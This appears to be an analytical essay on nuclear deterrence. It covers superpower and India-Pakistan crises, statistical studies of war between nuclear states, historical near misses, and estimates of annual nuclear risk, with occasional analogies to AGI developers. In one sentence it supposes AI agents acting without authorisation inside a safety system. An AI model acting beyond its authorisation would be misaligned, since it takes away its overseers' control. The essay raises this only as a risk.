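The United States and the Soviet Union came close to direct conflict in October 1973 over a war between their client states. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October. By 24 October Israeli troops had encircled an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Nixon that if the Americans would not help enforce the ceasefire, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. That night Nixon's senior advisers, meeting without him, raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, to DEFCON 3.

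The Soviet leaders did not answer the American alert with a nuclear alert of their own. Egypt dropped its request for superpower troops, the UN sent peacekeepers, and Washington pressed Israel to let supplies through to the trapped army. Soviet participants later recalled that the leadership had not decided to send troops and was puzzled by the American reaction. If they remembered correctly, the alert was meant to deter an intervention that was not imminent, and the pressure on Israel mattered more because it removed the reason to intervene.

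Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to a similar but much larger confrontation with NATO. Within days President Putin ordered his nuclear forces into a special state of readiness. NATO countries refused to send troops to fight or to police Ukrainian airspace, but they armed Ukraine, at first cautiously and then with tanks and longer-range missiles. In November 2024 the United States allowed Ukraine to fire American missiles into Russia. The same month, Russia broadened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

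Russia's war in Ukraine has killed far more than 1,000 soldiers, but it is not a war between nuclear states because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Russia and NATO have had only minor clashes, as when NATO aircraft shot down Russian drones over Poland in September 2025. Fear of escalation is probably the best explanation, since American leaders said openly that a direct fight with Russia could become a third world war. But Russia was also occupied in Ukraine and could not have expected to beat NATO in a conventional war, and no NATO government aimed to conquer Russia. Nuclear threats deterred direct entry into the war and perhaps slowed aid to Ukraine, but they did not stop most arms deliveries.

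### Kargil and the standoff of 2001–02

India and Pakistan each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. About a year later, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near Kargil that overlooked a road supplying Indian troops. India sent infantry, artillery and aircraft to drive them off, but ordered its pilots to stay on the Indian side of the line. By early July, India had retaken several important peaks. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington, where President Clinton insisted on a withdrawal.

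India counted 527 of its own dead at Kargil, while estimates for Pakistan range from a few hundred to several thousand, so whether enough people died for Kargil to count as a war depends on which figures one accepts. Pakistan's withdrawal is fairly easy to explain by its losses on the ground and American pressure. Fear of nuclear war is a more plausible explanation for India's decision not to widen the fighting, though staying on its own side of the Line of Control also won India foreign support.

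In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and sent several hundred thousand troops to the border, and Pakistan mobilised as well. A second attack in May 2002, which killed soldiers' relatives at an army camp, brought the two countries close to war. American diplomats got Pakistan to promise to stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir, and India began to withdraw in October. India has insisted since 1972 that outsiders should have no role in its disputes with Pakistan, but the Stimson Center account lists 1990, 1999 and 2001–02 as crises in which it accepted temporary outside help, mostly American. Mediation had time to work in 2002 because India took weeks to mobilise. Fear of nuclear war may well have made Indian leaders more willing to accept the result, but they also had other reasons to hesitate, since their army was slow and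 Pakistan had been forewarned.

### From border raids to missile strikes

India's later responses were quicker and reached further. After militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri in 2016, Indian troops raided across the Line of Control. After a bombing killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama in 2019, Indian aircraft attacked a site near Balakot, in Pakistan proper. Pakistani aircraft struck back the next day and shot down an Indian fighter. Pakistan soon returned the captured pilot, which made it easier for both governments to stop. Before these strikes, the two countries had not used air power against each other's territory since 1971, according to *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), a study based on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials.

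On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian Kashmir. India accused Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then suspended the Indus water-sharing treaty, which had survived every crisis since 1960. On 7 May it struck nine sites that it linked to militants. Two were in cities in Punjab, the Pakistani heartland, which observers had thought too sensitive to hit. India avoided Pakistani military targets to show restraint.

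Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft that night. The Stimson Center account finds evidence for up to four, and the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* also gives four. Clary points out that the crisis could have ended there, since India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that those losses were not enough to restore deterrence.

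By India's account, Pakistan sent waves of drones against Indian bases and cities over the next two nights, and India replied with drone strikes on Pakistani air defences. Pakistan publicly denied the attacks. India thought it was responding in kind, but to the Pakistani public the Indian strikes looked like new, unprovoked aggression.

The worst exchange came on the night of 9–10 May. India attacked at least 11 sites, most of them airbases and radars, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. One of India's targets was Nur Khan airbase, which is close to the capital and just over a kilometre from the offices that plan the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. McClafferty considers this attack the greatest risk of unintended escalation in the crisis, because Pakistan's leaders could have taken it for the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear command. A former Indian officer told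 her that hitting a target near a nuclear site was partly meant to show that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Clary is less alarmed and thinks India was still well short of the nuclear threshold.

The evidence for a direct hit on a nuclear site is much weaker. Republic World's *India Targeted Pakistani Air and Missile Bases Linked to Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* repeats the claim that India bombed the Kirana Hills, where many believe Pakistan keeps a nuclear facility. Clary traces this claim to false reports of radiation leaks and video of unknown origin, and the Indian Air Force denies bombing the hills.

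On 8 May the American vice president, J. D. Vance, said the war was "none of our business". The next day, after receiving what officials called alarming intelligence, he telephoned the Indian prime minister to urge restraint, apparently some hours before the heaviest strikes. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, then pressed both sides by telephone. On the morning of 10 May the Pakistani military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Within about three hours the defence minister said that none had been scheduled. Pakistan's director of military operations kept calling his Indian counterpart, and that afternoon they agreed on a ceasefire.

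The fighting between India and Pakistan lasted 88 hours, according to *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026). Estimates of the dead range from more than 70, in Al Jazeera's *حرب حديثة بلا نووي.. كيف يتصاعد الصراع بين الهند وباكستان؟*, to a little under 200, in the Stimson Center account. More than 50 people died near the Line of Control in the kind of shelling that had gone on there for decades, so the new missiles and drones may have caused fewer than half of the deaths.

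No single factor explains why the fighting between India and Pakistan ended. Clary thinks India's strikes and American persuasion together led Pakistan to stop, perhaps helped by a feeling that it had proved its point. India could have continued, but seems to have decided that further strikes were not worth the losses and danger. Both sides had limited aims. Fear of nuclear war probably mattered mostly indirectly, by ruling out a ground invasion and alarming Washington enough to get involved. A former Indian officer told McClafferty he had been sure the conflict would not go nuclear because that would hurt "both sides equally badly".

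India and Pakistan may well clash again. In November 2026, the Pakistani commentator Munir Akram warned in Geo News' *War is not an option* that India was still creating conditions that could trigger a new conflict. Akram is a partisan in the dispute, but Clary, who isn't, also expects another crisis.

### Waltz and Sagan on South Asia

The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan debated whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world safer. Gerson calls their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) the classic work on the subject. In later editions, they extended the debate to whether nuclear weapons have made India and Pakistan safer.

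Waltz held that even a small arsenal makes leaders careful, because nothing they could win in a war would be worth losing a few cities. He considered Kargil a success for deterrence because nuclear weapons kept the fighting small, even though they did not stop Pakistan from seizing some mountain posts. He did not expect them to protect every disputed ridge. His best evidence is the contrast with the wars before the bomb. India and Pakistan fought in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, and the last of these wars split Pakistan in two. They have not fought a war on that scale since both acquired nuclear weapons.

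Sagan objects that organisations control nuclear weapons, and organisations do not reliably behave like one sensible person. Armies tend to favour attack and to plan around their own narrow goals, and in Pakistan the army has often escaped civilian control. In his view, the Kargil planners believed the bomb would let them take territory safely, so nuclear weapons helped cause the fighting that Waltz credits them with containing. He also worried that a conventional operation could set off a nuclear response that neither government had planned.

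The two agree on most of the facts about Kargil but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. One crisis cannot settle that, though a series of crises is a little more informative. If governments learn caution from having nuclear weapons, one might expect confrontations to become milder as the two governments gain experience. Gerson suggests, from the Chinese case, that new nuclear states go through a learning period in which they are unsure how much their weapons protect them. That could explain Kargil, which came a year after the tests, but it is a poor explanation for the confrontation of May 2025, 27 years after them.

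The lessons India and Pakistan have since drawn may make things worse. Indian officials came away from 2025 believing they had shown there is room for conventional strikes below the nuclear threshold, while Pakistani officials believed they had closed that room by hitting back. McClafferty's interviews suggest that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control the escalation, and she argues that this confidence made them bolder in using non-nuclear force. This is the stability–instability paradox, and it supports Sagan's view of how crises start. The way crises have ended still favors Waltz, because leaders on both sides repeatedly stopped when they could have continued. However, the record would look the same if each crisis carried a modest chance of disaster and the two countries had been lucky so far.

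### How far the fighting went

Nuclear-armed states have fought each other. Chinese troops killed Soviet border guards, Pakistan seized Indian-held territory, and India bombed Pakistani airbases. The coexistence claim is therefore false even for nuclear powers if it means that such states leave each other alone. A weaker version, that they limit their fighting, fits these cases better. None of these fights became an invasion of the other side's heartland or an attempt to overthrow its government, and all of them stopped well short of what the two armies could have done.

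In each crisis since 2016, India and Pakistan have struck farther away and at more significant targets, moving from raids near the Line of Control to an air strike in Pakistan proper and then to missile attacks on major bases. The crises have not become steadily deadlier, since the earlier Kargil war killed several times as many people as the fighting in 2025. But one of McClafferty's interviewees expects the next confrontation to start where the two countries left off on 10 May, and Clary also thinks these crises will probably keep getting more severe.

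The evidence for restraint is weaker than a list of nine confrontations makes it seem. In several, the two sides hardly fired at each other, and two of the three serious fights were between the same pair of countries. In 1999, 2002 and 2025, India and Pakistan also had a stronger power, the United States, that both governments would listen to and that could help them stop. Washington and Moscow had no such power to help them in 1962.

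## Do statistics show that nuclear weapons prevent war?

Political scientists have tried to measure whether nuclear weapons prevent war by counting wars across all pairs of states over many decades. Unlike a list of crises, this method includes the years in which two nuclear states had no crisis and the many pairs of states that stayed at peace without nuclear weapons. The results range from an enormous pacifying effect to no detectable effect, mostly because there have been very few wars and very few nuclear states.

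### Counting wars by pair and year

In most of these studies, each row of data is a dyad-year, meaning one pair of states in one calendar year. India and Pakistan in 1971 make one row, and Bolivia and Norway in 1971 make another. A statistical model then turns the characteristics of each pair into a probability of conflict, as *Dyadic Models of Conflict* explains. Those characteristics typically include distance, alliances, trade, form of government, relative strength, and whether neither state, one or both had nuclear weapons. Ideally, the model compares pairs that differ only in nuclear status.

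In *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets*, Miller describes dyad-year models as the most common way to study the causes of conflict between states. For threats and clashes too small to count as wars, researchers use a separate, less reliable list of militarized disputes. Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years checking that list for *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001* and recommended dropping 251 cases, over 10 per cent of it. They could find no militarized incident in some of these cases, and others duplicated disputes already on the list.

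### Where the factor of 2.7 million came from

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both states have nuclear weapons. He found more disputes and more wars when only one state has them. He also concluded that nuclear weapons allow more risk-taking in smaller disputes, which would support the stability–instability paradox.

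According to Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, the earlier estimate made pairs of nuclear states some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller used different methods and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. In a post about the work, Bell and Miller (2013) attributed the earlier figure to a computational error.

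The raw counts help to explain how such a number could arise. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, takes them from Rauchhaus's data.

| Pairs of states | Dyad-years without war | Dyad-years with war |
|---|---|---|
| Both nuclear | 805 | 0 |
| All others | 454,752 | 62 |

The data contain no wars between two nuclear-armed states, so knowing that both states have nuclear weapons perfectly predicts that they are not at war. Statisticians call this problem separation. The usual model, logistic regression, estimates a coefficient β for the effect of nuclear weapons, and the odds of war are multiplied by e^β when both states have them. Under separation, a more negative β always fits a little better, so the best estimate is minus infinity. A computer program can't reach that, and may instead stop at some large negative number and report it. A factor of 2.7 million corresponds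 to a β of about −14.8, and with data like these, an estimate of that size depends more on where the calculation stopped than on the effect of deterrence.

### How surprising is a count of zero?

Among pairs of states that were not both nuclear-armed, war occurred in 62 of 454,814 dyad-years (a dyad-year is one pair of states in one year), or about one in 7,300. At that rate, the 805 dyad-years for pairs of nuclear states should produce about 0.11 wars. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect on war, the chance of seeing no war between nuclear states would be about 90 per cent.

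Comparing nuclear pairs with the average pair of states somewhat understates the case for deterrence, because the average pair has less to fight over. The United States and the Soviet Union had many more reasons to fight than Bolivia and Norway, which have none. Suppose that, without the bomb, nuclear pairs would have been 10 or 30 times as likely to fight as the average pair. These multiples are invented, and the calculation treats each pair of states in each year as an independent observation.

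| Likelihood of war without the bomb, relative to the average pair | Wars expected in 805 dyad-years | Chance of no war |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 33% |
| 30 times | 3.3 | 4% |

The absence of war between the Cold War superpowers is strong evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war only if the superpowers would otherwise have been extremely likely to fight, rather than moderately likely. The data can't settle this, since nobody observed the Cold War without nuclear weapons.

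Statistical corrections for separation rely on their own assumptions. A popular one, devised by the statistician David Firth, amounts in the simplest case to adding half an observation to each of the four cells in the table of counts. The nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 dyad-years, and their rate of war is about four and a half times that of the other pairs. (Beiser-McGrath says six times, apparently from rounded rates.) The correction therefore makes nuclear weapons appear to cause war, because it adds half a war to pairs that had none. Beiser-McGrath prefers a method that assumes in advance that very large effects are unlikely in either direction, and its estimate still links nuclear weapons with less war. Rainey (2017), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, also warns that Firth's assumption is often too strong, and that it produces smaller estimates and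 narrower margins of error than even a highly sceptical researcher would choose.

Kargil shows the same fragility. Rauchhaus's data contain no war between two nuclear states, so they do not count Kargil as a war, although it usually qualifies. Counting that single dyad-year as a war would end the separation and give nuclear pairs a rate of one war in 805 dyad-years, about nine times the rate for all other pairs. One disputed death toll can therefore change the finding from millions of times safer to nine times more dangerous, so it is not a sound basis for predictions about AI developers.

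Bell and Miller's result, "not significantly less likely," means that the data are compatible with either no effect or a large one. Bell and Miller allow that nuclear weapons may deter certain kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. That fits the confrontations since 1962, none of which became an attempt to conquer a nuclear state.

### Smaller conflicts and proxy wars

Disputes short of war are far more common than wars, so statistics on them should be more informative, even with the flaws in the dispute list. Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict, after adjusting for how often the two had fought before getting nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, were enemies long before 1998, and an analysis that leaves out this history may wrongly attribute their later disputes to the weapons. Bell and Miller's result conflicts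 with Rauchhaus's support for the stability–instability paradox.

Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight without facing each other directly. They added a measure of it and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. If so, Bell and Miller may have missed the paradox because the violence had shifted to indirect conflict, which their data did not cover. The Cold War certainly fits this pattern, since the superpowers stayed at peace with each other while arming opposite sides in other people's wars. For AGI controllers, the equivalent of a proxy war could be a campaign against a rival's smaller allies or suppliers, which a count of direct attacks would miss.

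Pairs of nuclear states also differ from one another. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) proposes a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the chance of conventional war, presumably because both sides are too afraid to start one. It then compares nuclear states with one another, whereas most earlier work compared them with non-nuclear states. In the model, the secure nuclear forces that Schelling recommended would make nuclear war less likely but conventional war more likely.

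Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more war, between two states when only one had nuclear weapons. Their evidence suggests that new nuclear states take an interest in more places and get into disputes with states they had never fought before. They do not think the bomb acts as a shield for attacks on stronger opponents. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violent aggression, although the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

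### Do nuclear weapons help states get their way?

Deterrence might look weak in counts of war because the benefit of the bomb appears in diplomacy instead. Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo argued in 2009 that if everyone can see that a state has become more powerful, the others will give it more of what it wants without a fight, so the bomb changes who gets what but has little effect on how often states fight. Their results fit this argument, as nuclear weapons seemed to affect diplomatic influence more than conflict.

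Other researchers have studied explicit threats, and they disagree. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that threats by nuclear states succeeded no more often than threats by other states. Matthew Kroenig studied only crises between nuclear states. He found that the side with more warheads won more often, and he argued that it could take greater risks. His data have 52 entries from 20 crises but cover only 26 pairs, because each pair is entered once from each side.

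The two findings could both be true, because having the bomb and having more bombs than a nuclear opponent are different advantages. But Kroenig's finding is less certain. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins kept all of Kroenig's judgements about who was superior and who won, corrected the calculation of uncertainty, and found that superiority was no longer statistically significant. Having an arsenal that could survive an attack had the most consistent effect of any part of nuclear posture. This fits Wohlstetter's argument about the weapons a country would have left after an attack, although Higgins calls the finding tentative and doubts that anyone can infer much from so few crises.

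### How long must the peace last?

Historians call the period since 1945 the long peace because the great powers have not fought another world war. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether the world has become more peaceful, whatever the cause. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) compares the pattern with a model in which nothing had changed. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates the results and explains the method.

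His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, the threshold for the top quarter. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see how unusual the later period was, he kept the dates of all 95 wars, gave each a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars.

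A long peace of this kind is therefore quite normal even if the danger of war never changes. War sizes vary so much that long runs of fairly small wars happen by chance, and then a single war kills more people than all of them combined. In the model where this danger stays constant, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

Clauset then estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years after 2003 before it could be distinguished from chance. With no large wars at all, it would have taken a few decades less, but Russia's war in Ukraine has already ruled out that shorter timeline. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, cites Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb for the blunter view that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. It also quotes a writer who, just after nearly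 forty years of peace had ended, took that peace as a sign that war was dying out.

Clauset's result is too insensitive a test to count as evidence against nuclear deterrence, though it is often taken that way. He counts wars anywhere in the world, and most pairs of states have no nuclear weapons. If the bomb prevented one Soviet-American war, his count of large wars would be lower by only one. He also notes that peace in Europe may have coincided with more wars elsewhere, leaving the global total about the same. In an interview for the Nautilus article *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said that a model that included who fought, where and why could somewhat shorten the time needed to tell whether the long peace is a real trend.

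### Other reasons for the postwar peace

John Mueller, an American political scientist, argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the absence of major war since 1945. He thought major war was already going out of fashion among developed countries, as duelling and slavery had. In his account, two world wars had shown what conventional weapons could do, the victors of 1945 were largely content with what they had, and the Soviet leaders preferred subversion to invasion. Nuclear war would be worse, but he thought leaders who already dreaded another world war did not need nuclear weapons to deter them.

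The First World War was also horrifying, but that did not prevent the Second from beginning 21 years later. Mueller answers that the second war in Europe depended on Hitler, which may be true but makes the peace sound less secure than his general argument does. His view also has difficulty explaining the Cuban missile crisis, in which fear of nuclear war in particular seems to have pushed both leaders towards a trade. Conventional war was still frightening, though. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, spent enormous sums on conventional forces throughout the Cold War. This suggests that neither side trusted nuclear weapons alone to deter the other.

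Democracy is a good explanation for why some pairs of nuclear states have not fought. Britain, France and the United States have been allies throughout the nuclear era and would probably not have fought each other even without nuclear weapons. But democracy cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace. Bipolarity, the division of power between two dominant states, could explain that, since each had one obvious main rival to watch. However, bipolarity ended with the Soviet Union in 1991, and the great powers have still not fought each other.

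American alliances may have kept the peace by protecting countries such as West Germany and Japan, which might otherwise have armed themselves against their neighbours. Part of that protection was nuclear, so alliances and nuclear weapons are not entirely separate explanations. Trade gives states something to lose by fighting, but the superpowers traded little with each other. The statistical evidence that alliances and trade prevent war is also disputed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined a study of smaller military disputes, with war as the outcome instead, and found no effect of either. That may mean that trade and alliances do not prevent war, or only that wars are too rare for the effect to show, which is also a problem for studies of nuclear weapons.

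Bell and Miller give two mundane reasons: war between great powers is very costly even without nuclear weapons, and most nuclear states are not close neighbours.

### Few rivals, and none chosen at random

Nine nuclear states make 36 possible pairs, but hardly any of those are serious rivalries. The 805 dyad-years in Rauchhaus's data, each a pair of states in a single year, include Britain and France year after year. Even the rivalries add less evidence than their number of dyad-years suggests, because little changes from one year to the next. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had the same borders and mostly the same leaders in 1975 as in 1974. In practice the evidence comes from perhaps half a dozen relationships.

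States also do not acquire nuclear weapons at random. A government that expects to be attacked has more reason to build them, so nuclear states may fight more than others even if the weapons make them safer, just as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than others. Beardsley and Asal tried to correct for this selection, and found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises. But states that finish a bomb also tend to be rich and well organised, or to have a powerful protector, so other countries might hesitate to attack them even without the bomb. These two biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

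A researcher can adjust for wealth, distance and past conflict, but not easily for what a government privately feared when it started its nuclear programme. Because there have been so few nuclear rivalries, records of what leaders feared and decided during particular crises are probably better evidence about deterrence than counts of wars. These records at least show whether leaders were thinking about nuclear retaliation when they chose to stop escalating.

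## How much of the nuclear record is luck?

Even if leaders decide to end a crisis, a misread signal or a subordinate's mistake could still start a nuclear war. The peace has been lucky to the extent that the same governments, with the same weapons and procedures, could easily have ended up in such a war. Historians look for evidence of this luck in near misses, while statisticians consider how long the peace has lasted.

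### Five near misses

On the night of 27 October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced near Cuba with exhausted batteries, among the American ships and aircraft hunting it. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and recalled in 1997 that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 shells. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not tell that they were firing past him. The commander of another submarine in the brigade told the National Security Archive that Savitsky thought war had started, called for an urgent dive and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called the captain back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

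Nobody who was on the tower ever publicly confirmed that order. Savitsky had died by 1997, and Arkhipov's account left out both the nuclear torpedo and his own part in restraining the captain. Vadim Orlov, who ran radio interception on B-59, gave a different account, which the National Security Archive has translated. He said the outburst came before the submarine surfaced, and that Savitsky controlled his anger and then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer. Savitsky probably did come close to using the torpedo, but any estimate of how close relies on second-hand memories.

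On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. A technician had put a training tape into a working computer, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. According to the same account, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles after six minutes. Radar stations detected nothing either. Officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

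NORAD then made sure that training tapes could not run on its main system, but Kimball (2019) reports that three more malfunctions set off the warning system within months. One was on 3 June 1980, when, by his account, President Carter's national security adviser was told in a 3 a.m. telephone call that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates that call to November 1979 instead, and traces the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 to computer tests and worn-out chips. It also reports that the defence secretary told Carter to expect another false alert, but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

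On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov reported it as a false alarm. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

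If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, his report alone would not have launched anything, although popular accounts say he saved the world. His superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, treat the incident as roughly equivalent to the second of three American alarm levels. At the third, the president joins the discussion and decides whether to launch.

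Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the American air force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw evidence of this and advised against raising the American alert level. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the exercise might have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger, and that the officers had acted correctly but on instinct. The historian Simon Miles has since argued from Soviet and East European records that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was imminent. If he is right, Perroots's restraint was sensible but did not prevent a war.

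In the most recent case, on 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India took two days to explain publicly and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, but later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. It had good reason to suspect an accident, since a single missile had arrived without warning in a quiet month. If the same mistake had happened on the night of 9–10 May 2025, when India was attacking Pakistan, it would have looked like another strike.

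### Did the safeguards work?

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz over South Asia, had already studied American nuclear accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. Tight coupling means one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

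Extra safeguards can make such a system more dangerous. In the 1960s, American bombers carrying nuclear weapons circled over the warning radar at Thule air base in Greenland. If commanders lost contact with the radar, the bomber crew could tell them whether the Soviets had attacked it or a communications link had failed. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed near the base. If it had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, NORAD would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, which was how NORAD expected a Soviet attack to begin.

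Two sensible precautions also combined badly during the Cuban crisis. An American spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Fighters took off from Alaska to protect it, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the crisis alert. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* quotes Sagan's observation that the only control left on these weapons was each pilot's discipline. The spy plane left Soviet airspace before any Soviet fighter reached it.

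Chatham House, the London research institute, also judges that the world has been lucky, and stresses that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. A system that relies on disobedience to avoid disaster is not reassuring, and it would be even less so if it involved AI agents that might act without authorisation.

The French strategist Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and rejects the idea that luck prevented catastrophe. In his view, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were careful, with rare exceptions, and none of the incidents came very close to nuclear use. The historian Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is similarly sceptical and suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. On this reading, the checks against radar and satellites in 1979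 caught errors by design rather than by luck.

Sagan and Tertrais can agree on what happened in 1979 and still disagree about how dangerous it was, because they differ over how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Suppose a false alarm causes a launch only if four safeguards fail, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail in one of every 10,000 alarms. But if a crisis makes each of them fail half the time, all four fail in one of every 16.

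Some safeguards did weaken in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues explain that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and that a warning from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. A false satellite alarm therefore needed support from radar in a calm year, but not when intelligence already pointed to war. The 1979 alarm, caused by a training tape, is good evidence about calm years but much weaker evidence about what the same mistake would have done in October 1962. Tertrais's reading is strongest for incidents like the 1979 alarm and weakest for B-59, where a captain who believed he was at war had the weapon on board.

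Organisations may also learn less from near misses than they should. In December 1962, the commanders of B-59 and the other Soviet submarines drafted a report to their superiors that left out the incident, and they tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s. For such reasons, the political scientist Andrew Bennett describes the known close calls as a biased and incomplete sample and presumes the true number is higher.

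### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so by 2026 rivals with nuclear weapons had gone 77 years without a nuclear war. If every year carries the same independent risk of nuclear war, p, the chance of going 77 years without one is (1 − p)^77. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, that chance is 0.99^77, or 46 per cent.

The highest annual risk, p, that is compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − p)^77 = 0.05, so p is 1 − 0.05^(1/77), or about 3.8 per cent. If the risk were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true risk is lower.

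| Constant annual risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 79% | 14% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war so far makes a risk of 10 per cent a year very hard to believe, but it is only weak evidence for a risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent. A record without nuclear war is only twice as likely at the lower risk, so someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should now put the chance of the lower one at about 67 per cent. Yet over the next 50 years, an annual risk of 0.1 per cent would mean a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, while an annual risk of 1 per cent would mean a 39 per cent chance.

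The assumption of constant risk is false. Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than 10 per cent of all the risk in 66 years. Weapons, warning systems and leaders have also changed since 1949. Hellman still assumes a constant future risk because nobody knows when the next such crisis will come.

The 3.8 per cent limit is best read as a limit on the average yearly risk, since the record is also consistent with one very dangerous year. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 80 per cent in 1962 and 1 per cent in every other year. The chance of having no nuclear war over the whole period would then be about 9 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent cut-off. The long peace is therefore very weak evidence about the chance of avoiding nuclear war in another crisis like Cuba.

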